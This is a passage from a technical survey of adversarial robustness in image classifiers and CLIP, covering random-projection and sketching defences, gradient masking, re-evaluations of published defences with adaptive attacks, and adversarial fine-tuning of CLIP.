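Carbone and colleagues apply Gaussian projections to images. They start from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. Earlier work suggested that adversarial changes mostly point away from this surface, so they reasoned that random directions would be more likely to pick up the features involved. But the lemma does not imply any protection, because if an attacker chooses a change without knowing S, the sketch preserves its length about as well as any other.

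Their first method, RP-Ensemble, builds on a pretrained classifier in three steps:

1. Draw several random matrices and project every training image with each of them.
2. Train a new classifier on each set of projected images, with the pretrained network's architecture except for a smaller first layer.
3. For a new image, add the class probabilities from all the new classifiers and the pretrained one, and choose the class with the highest total.

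Carbone and colleagues describe this as a kind of fine-tuning, but the pretrained network supplies only one of several votes. The method still applies the projections at test time.

Their second method, RP-Regularizer, adds a gradient penalty to the training loss. One version penalises ‖Sg‖₂², where g is the input gradient and S is a Gaussian sketch. Since S preserves squared length on average, this is the double backpropagation penalty with added randomness. Hoffman and colleagues' random vector is also a sketch, with one row, and it lets them avoid a separate backward pass for each class. In RP-Regularizer, the sketch saves no computation, because the program already has g and can compute its exact length with little extra work.

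The other version projects the image itself, maps it back to full size with some of the picture missing, and penalises the squared length of the input gradient at this restored image. Carbone and colleagues offer a proof that the two versions become equivalent, up to a constant factor, when k grows in proportion to d. The proof assumes that the restored image approaches the original, but a random projection onto half the dimensions removes half of an image's squared length on average, however large d is. The two versions therefore generally measure the gradient at different points.

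They tested both methods on small ReLU networks, with changes of up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. All the adversarial images came from attacks on the undefended network, and the defended models classified the same images. The table gives accuracies on MNIST. A projection size of 8 apparently means 8×8, or 64 numbers in place of 784, since the paper illustrates the method with 25×25 projections.

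| MNIST model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.13% | 5.91% | 0.71% | 34.83% | 28.96% |
| Trained on FGSM images | 99.13% | 98.91% | 32.55% | 96.08% | 95.82% |
| Trained on PGD images | 99.10% | 44.60% | 99.02% | 98.34% | 97.19% |
| RP-Ensemble, 15 projections of size 8 | 97.47% | 64.82% | 60.30% | 94.62% | 93.12% |
| RP-Ensemble, 6 projections of size 20 | 98.49% | 54.37% | 50.02% | 96.51% | 94.89% |
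| RP-Regularizer, projected images, λ = 0.5 | 97.53% | 69.12% | 52.39% | 94.44% | 91.96% |

The ensemble's accuracy varies less from attack to attack than that of the networks trained on a single attack, but the comparison is weak because those networks trained on a fixed set of attack images made for the undefended network. An accuracy of 99.02% therefore shows that they learned to classify such images, but not that they would resist PGD computed from their own gradients.

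Like Chin and colleagues' success rates, the results for the random projections measure only how well attacks transfer from another model. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest change that fools one network, and the resulting images often fail against a different one. Carbone and colleagues do not report results for a second ordinary network, trained from another random start without projections. That comparison would have shown how much of the gain comes from the sketch. They also did not attack the defended models directly. An attacker who knows the projection matrices can do so by differentiating through the whole ensemble, since each projection is a linear layer.

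The ensemble results on CIFAR-10 suggest that much of the gain comes from outvoting the pretrained network, which the attack targets. Undefended, that network had 76.52% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% on the Carlini-Wagner images. With projections of size 8, going from 3 to 12 new classifiers raised accuracy on the Carlini-Wagner images from 53.61% to 58.75%, but lowered clean accuracy from 67.66% to 62.99%. Each new classifier reduces the pretrained network's share of the vote, which helps on images designed to fool that network but causes more errors on clean images.

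RP-Regularizer reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 even more, to about 57%. The sketched-gradient version scored 57.10% on clean images and 57.85% on the DeepFool images, so those images no longer worked as attacks. On MNIST, accuracy on the PGD images ranged from 36.28% to 52.39% across six combinations of version and penalty strength, and a stronger penalty did not consistently improve it. Neither method has been shown to resist an attacker who targets the defended model.

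### Sketched layers for private training

In *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning*, Zhang and Wang (2021) sketch the layers of a network to protect the privacy of its training data. In collaborative learning, a server sends the current weights to several clients, and each client returns a gradient computed on its own data. The gradients reveal a lot about the data, even though the data never leave the client. A malicious client can take the difference between two successive versions of the weights, subtract its own contribution, and use the remainder to infer properties of the other clients' data or even reconstruct their images.

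In Zhang and Wang's method, the server draws a new CountSketch matrix S for each round and sends clients WSᵀ instead of the weights W. Each client sketches the layer's input x and computes (WSᵀ)(Sx), which equals Wx on average. If a client tries to estimate the change in W between two rounds, its estimate contains an error proportional to the weights, which are usually much larger than the change. In a test with two clients, one tried to infer a sensitive property of the other's photographs. It succeeded every time without sketching, but did no better than random guessing when sketching was used. An attacker who controlled the server still did better than chance despite the sketching.

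Sketches half as long as the original vectors did not reduce the final accuracy, but training often took longer. When all clients took part in every round, a small fully connected network needed 287 rounds instead of 82 to reach 97% accuracy on MNIST.

During training, these sketches lengthen the gradients that pass back through a layer. If the gradient arriving from the layer above is held fixed, Zhang and Wang's variance formula for CountSketch implies an expected squared length of (1 + (d − 1)/k)‖g‖₂². With k = d/2, this is almost three times the original squared length. The sketch also adds an error to the layer's output. Because this error grows with the features and weights, it resembles multiplicative feature noise and might make the later layers smoother.

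Zhang and Wang switch the sketch off at prediction time and use the full W, so an attacker who changes an input is attacking an ordinary network. Zhang and Wang did not test adversarial examples, and their privacy results do not measure how steep the trained network's loss is.

### LoRA and sketched weight gradients

Malekmohammadi and Farnadi (2026), in *Lora Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching*, study a variant of LoRA that trains only B in the adapted weights W₀ + BA and leaves A at its random starting values. They show that A then acts as a Gaussian sketch of the weight gradient.

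Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's whole weight matrix, and let A have r rows and entries with variance 1/r. By the chain rule, the gradient for B is GAᵀ. A gradient descent step of size η changes B by −ηGAᵀ, so it changes the layer's weights by

−η·GAᵀA = −η·[G + G(AᵀA − I)],

where I is the identity matrix. The first term in the brackets is the update from full fine-tuning, and the second is random noise with mean zero. A lower rank r means more noise. In the GPT-2 model that Malekmohammadi and Farnadi used, the sketched dimension is 768 and r is 16, so the formula for SᵀSg gives an average squared length of 1 + 769/16, or about 49 times that of G.

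Because A never changes, every update to a row of the weight matrix stays within the same r directions, and the errors do not average out over training as they would if the noise were redrawn at each step. LoRA usually trains A as well, in which case the equation holds only approximately.

Malekmohammadi and Farnadi studied robustness to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a particular text was in the training data. They scored the attack by the area under the ROC curve, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. On a dataset of company emails, the score was 0.876 after full fine-tuning, 0.757 after ordinary LoRA and 0.614 after LoRA with A frozen. The models also got worse at predicting new text in that order, with perplexity rising from 18.49 to 19.66 to 21.90, so some of the privacy gain may come from fitting the training data less closely.

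The sketch acts on the weight gradient, so none of this tests adversarial robustness. Given a gradient u at its output, the adapted layer passes back W₀ᵀu + AᵀBᵀu. The random matrix affects only the second term, so the steepness from the pretrained weights can remain, as with PACE.

*Randomized Matrix Sketching for Neural Network Training and Gradient Monitoring* (Antil and Verma, 2025) uses sketches to follow weight gradients during training. Engineers monitor these gradients because very small or very large ones can indicate that training is failing. Storing the gradient matrices at five checkpoints for a network with 16 layers of 1,024 units takes about 320 megabytes. Antil and Verma instead keep sketches of each layer's features, averaged over recent batches, and these take 1.7 megabytes however long monitoring lasts.

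They use the length of one of these sketches as a stand-in for the gradient norm. This length varied between about 100 and 10,000 in a network that learned MNIST successfully, and stayed near 100 in one that failed to learn. But a layer's weight gradient is the product of its input features and the gradients backpropagated to its output, and the sketch contains only the features. If the network fitted every example perfectly, its weight gradients would be zero, but the sketch could still be large. They do not compare the stand-in with the true gradient norms, so the experiment shows that it can distinguish a network that learned from one that did not, but not that it measures the gradient norm accurately.

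Antil and Verma also trained networks with weight gradients reconstructed from the sketches. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 98% to 93–95%. On CIFAR-10, where they sketched only the fully connected layers, it stayed at 80%. Their method computes the gradients passed between layers exactly, so it neither approximates nor penalises the input gradient. They did not test the networks on adversarial examples.

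### Inputs chosen to defeat a sketch

The guarantees for sketches apply to vectors chosen independently of S. An attacker who knows S can choose a vector for which they fail, since any matrix with fewer rows than columns maps some nonzero vectors to zero. In the CountSketch example above, the vector (1, 0, −1, 0) has squared length 2, but its two nonzero entries cancel, so its sketch is (0, 0).

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) gives an example of the opposite error. The squared dot product of a vector x and a row s of random signs estimates ‖x‖₂² correctly on average if x does not depend on s. If x has 100 entries and an attacker sets x equal to s, the true squared length is 100 but the estimate is 10,000.

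An attacker who cannot see S may still learn about it by submitting vectors and observing the estimated lengths. Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025), in *The Cost of Compression*, study how many such queries it takes to find a vector on which the estimate fails. If the attacker ignores the answers and tries vectors blindly, the number grows exponentially with the sketch size k. If the attacker uses the answers, it grows much more slowly:

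- The standard estimator returns the length of the sketch, suitably scaled. Earlier attacks defeat it with a number of queries proportional to k, so doubling the sketch size only doubles the work.
- More careful estimators add noise to their answers or use only part of the sketch for each one. These can answer about k² queries safely, so doubling the sketch size quadruples the work.

Ahmadian and colleagues prove that no linear sketch can do much better than the second bound. Their attack uses about k² queries, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the required accuracy. Each query combines a random value in one fixed coordinate with fresh Gaussian noise in many others. The reply only needs to indicate whether the vector's length exceeds a threshold. The attacker multiplies each noise vector by +1 or −1 according to the reply and adds the results.

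The attack works because the estimator cannot completely separate the signal from the noise in a compressed vector. Noise that happens to raise the estimate makes the reply "above" slightly more likely. Each reply therefore reveals a little about S, and the sum builds up a direction that the sketch estimates incorrectly.

The theorem requires the original dimension to be at least on the order of k². With high probability, either a constant fraction of the replies are wrong, or the attacker obtains a vector on which the best estimator for these queries is off by a chosen factor. The theorem does not guarantee a vector on which every estimator fails. Woodruff and Zhou describe a related limit for long data streams in which entries can rise and fall. In that setting, any linear sketch that withstands adaptive inputs needs memory that grows as a power of the vector's length, far more than a sketch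 for inputs fixed in advance.

Ahmadian and colleagues see structural parallels with attacks on image classifiers, but their bounds do not carry over directly. A norm estimator fails when its estimate is far from the true length, whereas a classifier fails when a small change to the input alters its label. If a sketch maps a change to zero, a norm estimator may be badly wrong, but a classifier that receives only the sketch will give the same label. The norm attack also has no perturbation budget around a natural image, so its final vector may be useless to an attacker who can change each pixel by only 4/255.

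The theorem's condition on the original dimension probably also fails for 512 features and k = 64, because k² is 4,096. Someone who has the classifier's weights can compute its gradients directly, without needing k or k² queries to discover the sketch. So even if an estimator safely answers k² queries about length, a classifier may not withstand k² attempts to change its label.

A defender could draw a new S for every input, but the theorem assumes a fixed matrix and does not cover this case. An attacker could respond by averaging gradients over many draws, as Popovic and colleagues did when they removed the apparent benefit of noise layers.

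## Small gradients that do not mean robustness

A model's input gradient can be close to zero at an image even though a tiny change to that image would change the model's prediction. This is one form of gradient masking, which has three common causes. The model may be so confident that its loss barely responds to the input, the loss may be flat at the image but steep a short distance away, or randomness in the model may hide the slope from an attacker who computes the gradient only once. A gradient penalty can cause the first two, and noise left on at test time can cause the third.

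### Confident models

For a classifier with two classes, the margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−m)). By the chain rule, the input gradient of the loss is the input gradient of the margin times a factor with magnitude 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.269 at m = 1.

Multiplying both scores by 10 raises the margin m to 10 and makes its gradient ten times as long. The factor on the original margin gradient is then 10/(1 + e^10), or about 0.00045, so the loss gradient is almost 600 times smaller than before. But the predicted class changes where m = 0, and scaling the scores does not move those points. The decision boundary therefore stays in place, and every image is as far from it as before.

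Suppose the margin is linear and its original gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 50, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Changing every pixel by t can lower the margin by 50t, so the image changes class at t = 0.02, or 5.1/255, with or without the scaling. For an attack at 8/255, a linear estimate from the scaled model's loss gradient gives a rise in loss of 0.0007, while the actual rise is 5.7.

Training can produce this scaling even if nobody intends to deceive. Once the margin exceeds about 1.3, enlarging all the scores lowers both the loss and its input gradient, so a penalty on the loss gradient favors larger scores. A penalty on the squared Jacobian of the scores would instead grow a hundredfold if the scores grew tenfold.

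A better estimate of robustness is the margin divided by the norm of its gradient, m/‖∇m‖, where the gradient is measured in the dual of the norm that bounds the attack. In the example, this ratio is 0.02 both before the scaling (1/50) and after it (10/500). With more than two classes, the estimate is the smallest ratio across the wrong classes.

The margin must be calculated from the raw scores. If we use the difference between the two class probabilities instead, the ratio rises from 0.0235 to about 22, which would mean that an attacker had to change each pixel by 22 times its full range. Finlay and Oberman's bound uses probabilities, but it subtracts a term for the departure from linearity, and that term is large for the scaled model.

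The ratio gives the exact distance only if the margin is linear. If the margin also falls by 2,500t² because the surface is curved, the image changes class at t = 0.0124, or 3.2/255, while the ratio still gives 5.1/255. An attack at 4/255 would then succeed, even though the image would be safe according to the ratio.

*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) compares two published scores of this kind. Linearized robustness is the ratio at the image itself. CLEVER samples many random nearby points and uses their gradients to estimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. This accounts for some of the curvature, but the samples can still miss the steepest part of the surface. On ten images and 14 classifiers, CLEVER took 239 seconds and linearized robustness took 27.

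### Steep slopes a short distance away

Rounding a model's scores to a very fine grid makes the gradient zero almost everywhere but barely changes the predictions. An attacker can still estimate the slope by comparing the loss at two inputs far enough apart that their scores differ by more than a grid step.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied a defence with larger jumps. Its activation function, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer (10% of them in the version they attacked) and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image changes which outputs are kept, which makes the class scores jump. As the input moved in a random direction, the scores jumped repeatedly before it had changed by 0.1%. They stayed nearly constant between jumps, so the gradient at any point there was small and did not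 reflect the jumps nearby.

The defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255 was 13.1% with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16% with an attack that estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 random perturbations at each step.

Other defences process the image with a function that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The forward pass runs the real defence, and the backward pass replaces the function with a similar smooth one. If the function only cleans up the image, its output is close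 to its input, and the attacker can skip it in the backward pass.

A gradient penalty does not add jumps like these, but it flattens the loss only at the training images. Further from the image, the penalised Swin-B had a steeper loss than the adversarially trained Swin-B.

### Randomness that hides the slope

If a model draws random numbers each time it runs, the gradient from one run is the average gradient plus noise. Suppose the average gradient has the same size at every pixel, and the noise at each pixel is Gaussian with a standard deviation ten times that size. The gradient from one run then has the correct sign for 54% of the pixels, and a step along those signs achieves only 8% of the largest possible first-order rise in loss. Averaging the gradient over 40 runs raises these figures to 74% and 47%.

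Averaging gradients over random draws makes the test fair because the defence's accuracy is also an average over random draws. An attacker who knows how the model draws its random numbers, but not which ones will come next, should look for an image that the model usually gets wrong. This means maximising the expected loss, whose gradient equals the expected gradient of the loss. Averaging more samples therefore estimates that gradient more accurately without giving the attacker any information about future draws. The tester then scores the altered image with fresh draws.

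Athalye and colleagues used this approach, called expectation over transformation, against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly sets some features in each layer to zero. Its developers had tested it only against attacks that took one gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each step reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with perturbations of up to about 8/255. Accuracy was below 10% even when an attack counted as successful only if the model erred in all ten runs.

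To test a defence that averages predictions over random inputs, an attack has to include that averaging at every step. Mixup inference, for example, blends the input with several random images and averages the resulting scores. Its developers instead ran separate attacks and averaged the finished adversarial images, and they measured about 57% accuracy under attack. When Tramèr and colleagues differentiated through the whole blending step at each iteration, accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the defence.

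### Re-tests of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, all claimed, without proof, to be robust against attackers who can see the model. Seven relied on masked gradients. Under the new attacks, four of these had 0% accuracy, two had 5% and 9%, and the seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% on MNIST. The other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, withstood the attacks.

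By 2020, most developers were designing attacks to test their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences with new attacks, which substantially reduced the robustness of all 13, often to the level of an undefended model. The developers of 12 defences replied and confirmed the results.

The table gives examples on CIFAR-10, the first two from Athalye and colleagues and the rest from Tramèr and colleagues. The budget is about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it is about 2.6/255.

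| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after re-test | Main change to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Smooth function in the backward pass |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | Skipped the image clean-up in the backward pass |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Slope averaged over a wider area |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Removed unstable functions; attacked the margin |
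| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Larger steps, more of them, and a second attack |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Differentiated through the blending |

Adversarial training did worse with thermometer encoding than on its own, for which Athalye and colleagues measured 47%. The attack used in training had been too weak.

These results show that a developer's own attack, even one designed for the defence, is weak evidence of robustness until someone else has tried to break the defence. They do not give a failure rate for defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose their defences to illustrate different ideas, and neither set includes an input-gradient penalty.

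### ME-Net

In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed a defence that deletes random pixels and then reconstructs the image. They reasoned that the deletions would break up the attacker's carefully arranged pattern and the reconstruction would restore the larger structure that people use to recognise objects.

The reconstruction assumes that a few simple patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, describe most of the image's pixel matrix. In most CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five such patterns account for 90% of the sum of the squared pixel values. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten masked and reconstructed copies of each image. At test time, the defence draws one new random mask per image.

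Yang and colleagues first tested ME-Net against attackers who could not see the model. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it kept between 91.3% and 93.6% accuracy on adversarial images made for a separately trained copy of the network under test. It kept 87.4% under the Boundary attack, which uses only the predicted label, and 93.0% under SPSA, which uses the scores. An undefended network had at most 24.8% under any of these attacks. For attackers with full access, they used BPDA, because the reconstruction has no convenient derivative.

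Tramèr and colleagues noticed that this attack used only one random mask per step. Restarting the attack repeatedly does not help much if every step follows a noisy gradient. The two gradient-free attacks also tend to do badly against random defences, because the answers to their queries keep changing.

They first reproduced the original attack, using 200 steps of PGD, on models that Yang and colleagues supplied. Accuracy was 35% with ordinary training and 50% with adversarial training, consistent with the published results. Averaging the gradient over 40 masks at each step reduced these figures to 15% and 32%. The same architecture reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so here too the defence weakened adversarial training.

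Training on masked and reconstructed images had apparently made the network slightly more robust. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the masking and reconstruction and attacked the network alone, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, although it had never trained on adversarial examples. Most of the rest of the reported robustness came from the weak attack used in the original evaluation.

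### Checks for a penalty or noise result

The re-tests suggest several checks for a claim that a gradient penalty or feature noise improves robustness:

- **Gradient-free attacks.** Attacks with full access to the model should do at least as well as attacks that only query it. If they do worse, the gradients are misleading. Adversarial images borrowed from another model are a poor substitute, because even the best of these attacks typically succeed less than half the time.
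- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy should fall to zero as ε grows. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image plain grey, so no classifier can do better than always guessing one class. The developers of the error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at that budget and took the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking.
- **More attack steps.** The attack should run until further steps make no difference. For ensemble diversity, tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Three restarts and a different kind of attack removed the rest.
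- **Attacks on the margin.** The cross-entropy gradient can be 100,000 times smaller on a confident prediction than on an uncertain one, while the margin gradient usually varies by less than a factor of ten. In one evaluation whose version of PGD did not take the sign of the gradient, the attack succeeded 8.5% of the time on cross-entropy and over 32% on the margin.

If noise stays on at test time, each of these attacks also needs to average over it. Athalye and colleagues also consider it a warning sign if a single-step attack beats an iterative one, or if random sampling within the perturbation budget finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.

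The penalised Swin-B passes the four checks in the list. AutoAttack covers several of them automatically, but Tramèr and colleagues warn against relying on it alone. AutoAttack had been run on four of the defences they studied, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. A model that passes every check may still fail against an attack nobody has tried.

### Structural gradient alignment

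Wang and colleagues propose structural gradient alignment, a measure that can be computed without an attack. It compares where the input gradient changes across the image with where the image itself changes. They base it on the observation that robust models' gradients tend to follow the shapes in an image.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on an unlabelled image and compute the input gradient of the loss, treating the model's own prediction as the correct answer.
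2. Replace each gradient entry with its sign, setting small entries to zero in some versions.
3. Smooth the image and the sign map, and mark the strongest edges in each.
4. Score how well the two edge maps match, and average the scores over several images.

One of the matching scores is twice the number of edge pixels the two maps share, divided by the total number of edge pixels in both. The method keeps only the gradient's signs, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant does not affect the result, unless the version in use drops entries below a fixed size. The method therefore avoids the scaling problem in the two-class example.

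Wang and colleagues tested the new measure on 38 models in four groups: two of image classifiers, one of CLIP-type models, and one of systems that answer questions about images. Within each group, they ranked the models by accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and counted how many pairs the measure put in the same order. Random ordering would get 50% right. With ten unlabelled photographs of faces or places, the average agreement was 83.72%. It rose to 85.36% when they chose the settings using other models whose order they already knew.

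| Model group | Agreement, face images | Agreement, place images |
|---|---|---|
| 13 classifiers, ℓ2 attacks | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| 14 classifiers, ℓ∞ attacks | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| 7 CLIP-type models, ℓ∞ attacks | 80.1% | 76.9% |
| 5 question-answering systems, ℓ∞ attacks | 76.2% | 69.9% |

The first group of models is probably the easiest to rank, because 12 of them are residual networks from one earlier study, trained at four widely spaced budgets. Across the first three groups, the new measure averaged 87.3% agreement, against 81.3% for CLEVER and 79.4% for linearized robustness. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the positions of the gradient entries, the new measure's average agreement over all four groups fell from 83.7% to 62.1%, so it depends largely on where the gradient is positive or negative.

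It is also fast, taking 18 seconds to score all 14 classifiers in the second group, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to evaluate just one of them on 1,000 images, so it is useful for deciding which models to attack first. But it only ranks models within a group and does not estimate robust accuracy. It also repeatedly ranked one CLIP-type model fifth of seven, although that model was the most robust under PGD.

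Of the 38 models, 35 had been adversarially trained or used an adversarially trained image encoder, so the results provide little evidence about models trained with gradient penalties or feature noise, or about defences that mask gradients. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to score well might also make it more robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' experiments give reason for caution, because one of their networks learned gradients that resembled image edges without becoming robust.

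## Fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial images with lower gradient norms

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, classifies images by comparing them with text. Its image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and its text encoder does the same for text. OpenAI trained both networks on pairs of images and captions, using a contrastive loss that rewards high similarity between an image and its own caption and low similarity between that image and other captions.

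To classify an image with CLIP, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "This is a photo of a lion". CLIP embeds the image and the prompts, and the predicted class is the one whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the classes.

CLIP is very easy to attack. In *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2025) tested it on 15 datasets. Its average accuracy fell from 64.90% on clean images to 7.21% under 20 steps of PGD at 1/255. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 59.13% to 1.48%.

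### The gradient at the image embedding

Let u be the image embedding and tₖ the text embedding of class k, both scaled to length 1. The score of class k is τ·(u·tₖ), where u·tₖ is the cosine similarity and τ is a scale factor learned in pretraining, about 100 in the released models. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities pₖ. With a thousand classes and no scale factor, the correct class could get at most about 0.7% of the probability, because cosines only range from −1 to 1.

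The loss L is −log p_c, where c is the correct class. Let yₖ be 1 for that class and 0 for every other. The derivative of the loss with respect to score k is pₖ − yₖ, and the derivative of that score with respect to u is τtₖ. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂u = τ Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) tₖ.

The probabilities sum to 1 and so do the labels, so the coefficients pₖ − yₖ sum to zero. If every text embedding contains the same vector m, so that tₖ = m + rₖ, the m terms cancel and only the differences between classes remain:

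∂L/∂u = τ Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ) rₖ = τ Σ_{k≠c} pₖ (tₖ − t_c).

The length of this gradient is therefore at most τ·(1 − p_c)·D, where D is the largest distance between the correct class's text embedding and any other class's.

Suppose two classes have text embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.8, which puts them 0.632 apart. An image has a similarity of 0.27 to the correct prompt and 0.25 to the wrong one. With τ = 100, the scores are 27 and 25, which gives the correct class a probability of 88%. The gradient at u has length 100 × 0.119 × 0.632 = 7.5. To change the class, an attacker has to move u by 0.02/0.632, or about 0.032, which is 3% of its length.

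### From the embedding to the pixels

An attacker changes pixels, so the gradient has to pass back through the image encoder. Let h be the encoder's output before scaling, so that u = h/‖h‖, and let J be the Jacobian of h with respect to the pixels. The input gradient is

g = (1/‖h‖) · Jᵀ (I − uuᵀ) ∂L/∂u,

where I is the identity matrix. The factor I − uuᵀ removes the part of the gradient that points along u, because making h longer or shorter does not change u. Division by ‖h‖ also rules out a shortcut that weakens additive feature noise. If training made h ten times as long, J would grow tenfold too, and the input gradient would stay the same.

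The size of g therefore depends on the scale factor, the spread of the text embeddings, the prediction error and the encoder. As with other classifiers, rescaling the scores changes the gradient without moving the class boundary. The table shows this for the two-class example.

| Scale factor τ | Probability of correct class | Length of gradient at u | Change in u needed to switch class |
|---|---|---|---|
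| 10 | 55% | 2.8 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 88% | 7.5 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9999% | 0.0000013 | 0.032 |

The gradient is smaller when τ is 10 or 1,000 than when it is 100. The spread of the text embeddings also scales the differences between class scores. Moving all the embeddings halfway towards their common centre halves these differences, as halving τ would, and doesn't change the ranking of the classes. Penalising the loss gradient while leaving τ trainable could therefore produce gradient masking.

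Comparing the margin with the norm of its gradient avoids this problem. For CLIP, the margin is a difference in similarity, and to first order an image withstands a per-pixel budget of ε if, for every wrong class k,

u·(t_c − tₖ) > ε · ‖J_uᵀ(t_c − tₖ)‖₁,

where J_u is the Jacobian of the scaled embedding u. In the example, the left side is 0.02, so at 1/255 the ℓ1 norm on the right has to be below 5.1. Fine-tuning can meet this condition by moving the image embedding further from the boundary or by making the encoder less sensitive in the directions that separate the classes.

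### The TeCoA objective

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced the standard way of doing this, TeCoA, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2023). It applies the min-max objective of adversarial training to CLIP's text-based classifier:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of −log p_c(x + δ) ].

Here θ contains only the weights of the image encoder. PGD searches for the change δ that most reduces the probability of the correct prompt, and the weight update then moves the attacked image's embedding towards that prompt's embedding and away from the others. The text embeddings stay fixed at their pretrained values, so training cannot lower the loss by moving them closer together. For a small perturbation budget ε, the objective is again approximately L + ε‖g‖₁, where the second term penalizes the norm of the loss gradient taken all the way back to the pixels.

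Dong and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with TeCoA on ImageNet, using a perturbation budget of 1/255. This raised average accuracy under PGD at the same budget from 7.21% to 38.91%, but lowered clean accuracy from 64.90% to 52.62%. Much of the later work tries to recover the lost clean accuracy.

### The modality gap

*Stabilizing Modality Gap & Lowering Gradient Norms Improve Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of VLMs* (Dong, Koniusz, Qu and Ong, KDD 2025) is one of these later papers. VLMs are vision-language models such as CLIP. The title doesn't specify whether the gradients are taken with respect to the pixels, the embeddings or the weights, how the method lowers them, or how much robustness it adds. In the subspace paper, Dong and colleagues cite it only as an example of adversarial fine-tuning. But the gradient formula and separate research on the modality gap give some idea of how the gap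 and gradient norms could be related.

The modality gap is the separation between the regions that image embeddings and text embeddings occupy. A photograph of a dog and the caption "a dog" lie in different regions, even though the contrastive loss rewards similarity between them. Researchers describe this gap by the vector between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding.

This separation affects CLIP's loss gradient only indirectly. Adding the same vector to every text embedding adds the same amount to every score, so the probabilities, the loss and the input gradient don't change for any image. But the embeddings have a fixed length. If the text embeddings share a large common component, less of that length is left for the differences between classes, and the gradient shrinks. Shrinking these differences acts like lowering the scale factor, which doesn't move the class boundaries.

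Experiments on clean accuracy do not favour any particular size of gap between image and text embeddings. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, moved CLIP's image and text embeddings closer together or further apart and tested the model on tasks such as recognising objects, satellite images and house numbers. Changing the gap could improve accuracy, but they did not aim to develop a method from this and left the relation between gap and accuracy to later work. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, ran similar tests on several models and found that some datasets benefited from a slightly larger gap and others from the original one.

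### Why training leaves a gap

Chowers and colleagues attribute the gap between image and text embeddings to CLIP's initialisation. A newly initialised CLIP places all images in one tight cluster and all texts in another, and the distance between the clusters is large relative to their size. They prove that the first updates mainly reduce each cluster's spread along the line between the two. This happens because the updates push the embeddings closest to the other cluster away from it most strongly.

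After that, the loss pulls each text toward its own image and pushes it away from the images in the batch, with strengths given by the softmax weights. If the weights that each embedding receives add up to 1, the pull and push cancel exactly along the gap. Training then aligns the images and texts in every other direction and leaves the gap unchanged. The loss can still get close to zero, because it only requires each image to be much closer to its own caption than to the other captions.

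The resulting gap vector is orthogonal (at right angles) to all the differences among images and among texts. In several pretrained models, Chowers and colleagues measured cosines near zero between the gap and these differences. In their simulations, the condition on the weights held only approximately, and only after the first part of training. When they set the temperature (the number that divides the distances in the contrastive loss) to 1 or more, the gap closed completely, so the result depends on the training settings as well as the starting point.

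### Closing the gap after training

They define robustness as the probability that the text nearest to an image, by Euclidean distance, stays the same when random noise is added to the text embeddings. Moving the image embeddings towards the text embeddings along the gap always increases this probability if the gap is orthogonal to the differences among text embeddings and the noise has mean zero, equal variance in every dimension, and no correlation between dimensions.

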